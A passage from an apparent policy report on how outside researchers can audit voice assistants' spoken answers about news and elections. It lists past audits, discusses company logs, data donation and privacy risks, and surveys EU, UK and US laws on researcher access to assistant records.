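An audit can also test whether an assistant's answers improve after a correction is published. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content before and after it published articles about them. Several models gave misinformation both times, so publishing a good correction did not guarantee that they would use it.

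| Audit | Date of test | Speech or text? |
|---|---|---|
| Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, news | 2019 | Speech, on one Echo Plus |
| Hong and colleagues, cancer screening | Published 2021 | Speech, plus linked web pages |
| VERIFY, Trump and Harris | September 2024 | Speech, on several Echo devices |
| BBC/EBU, news | May and June 2025 | Text |
| States United Democracy Center, voting | Late 2025 and early 2026 | Summary does not mention speech |
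| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, elections | 2026 | Wording from typed searches; no mention of speech |

Published audits of the 2026 voice modes seem to be scarce, although hundreds of millions of people use these products. Text results are a poor substitute because a company may use a faster model for speech, shorten the replies or drop the links. If a text answer gives a registration deadline in its fourth paragraph, the spoken version could leave it out. Asking the same questions in both modes on the same day would show how much the spoken answers omit.

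### Answers that leave no public record

Public archives keep old copies of many web pages, but not of spoken answers. By the time an auditor repeats a question that produced a false claim about an election, the company may already have fixed the answer. This is partly why so many of Alexa's known failures came to light through videos that people happened to film.

Companies can see much more than outside auditors. An outside auditor could have found the unequal answers, but not how many people had asked for them. Amazon's count of 14,000 questions about Trump must have come from its own records, and the public learned of it only after Senator Lindsey Graham had written to Amazon demanding an explanation and the company had briefed staff of the House Judiciary Committee.

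Users also have part of the record, because Alexa and Siri keep some past exchanges in their apps. Volunteers can give these to researchers, a method known as data donation, which captures questions people actually ask at home. But volunteers may not be typical users, and they may delete the exchanges that would interest an auditor most.

A useful company log would hold the words the assistant recognised, the text of its reply, the documents it used, the model version, the type of device and the date. It would not need recordings of anyone's voice, but it would still be sensitive. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs without users' names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches. A company can reduce the risk by letting auditors work on its premises, or by publishing only questions that many people have asked.

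### Legal rights to the records

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, which normally includes their own exchanges with an assistant, but it does not give researchers access to other people's exchanges.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Since 29 October 2025, it has let approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to elections or public debate. These companies must also pay for an independent audit every year. The Act's definition of a search engine includes services that take a "voice request", so an assistant that searches the web could qualify. But the full duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, which need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first designations, in April 2023, included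 Google Search, Bing, Amazon's shop and Apple's App Store. Designating a shop does not cover the same company's voice assistant, so a researcher has to check whether the Commission has since added the assistant. The Act also makes it simpler for researchers to get publicly accessible data, but this is little help with answers that were never public.

Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has imposed transparency duties on AI-generated text published to inform the public. These duties probably don't cover a private spoken reply, which is hardly a publication. Even where they apply, they concern whether AI produced a text, not where its facts came from.

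People in the United Kingdom have a similar right to their own data. Ofcom, the media regulator, said in November 2024 that chatbots which search several websites count as search services under the Online Safety Act 2023. The main duties of such services concern illegal content and the protection of children, not one-sided answers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write regulations that would give researchers access to online services' data, but researchers gain no access to logs under this power until such regulations are in force. The Media Act 2024 provides for rules that would make the main voice assistants play British radio stations on request, but these rules do not cover how assistants answer questions.

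No general federal law in the United States gives researchers access to an assistant's logs. A 2023 Senate bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have given them access to data from large social media platforms, but it did not pass. Some states, including California, let residents request the personal information that a company holds about them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, such as an advertised accuracy rate that the company knows to be false. The White House's demand for "ideologically neutral" AI applies only to AI that the government buys.

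American law can also punish a company for keeping too much data. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them. A log that stores text without audio or account details would lower that risk, though the text of a child's question can still identify the child.
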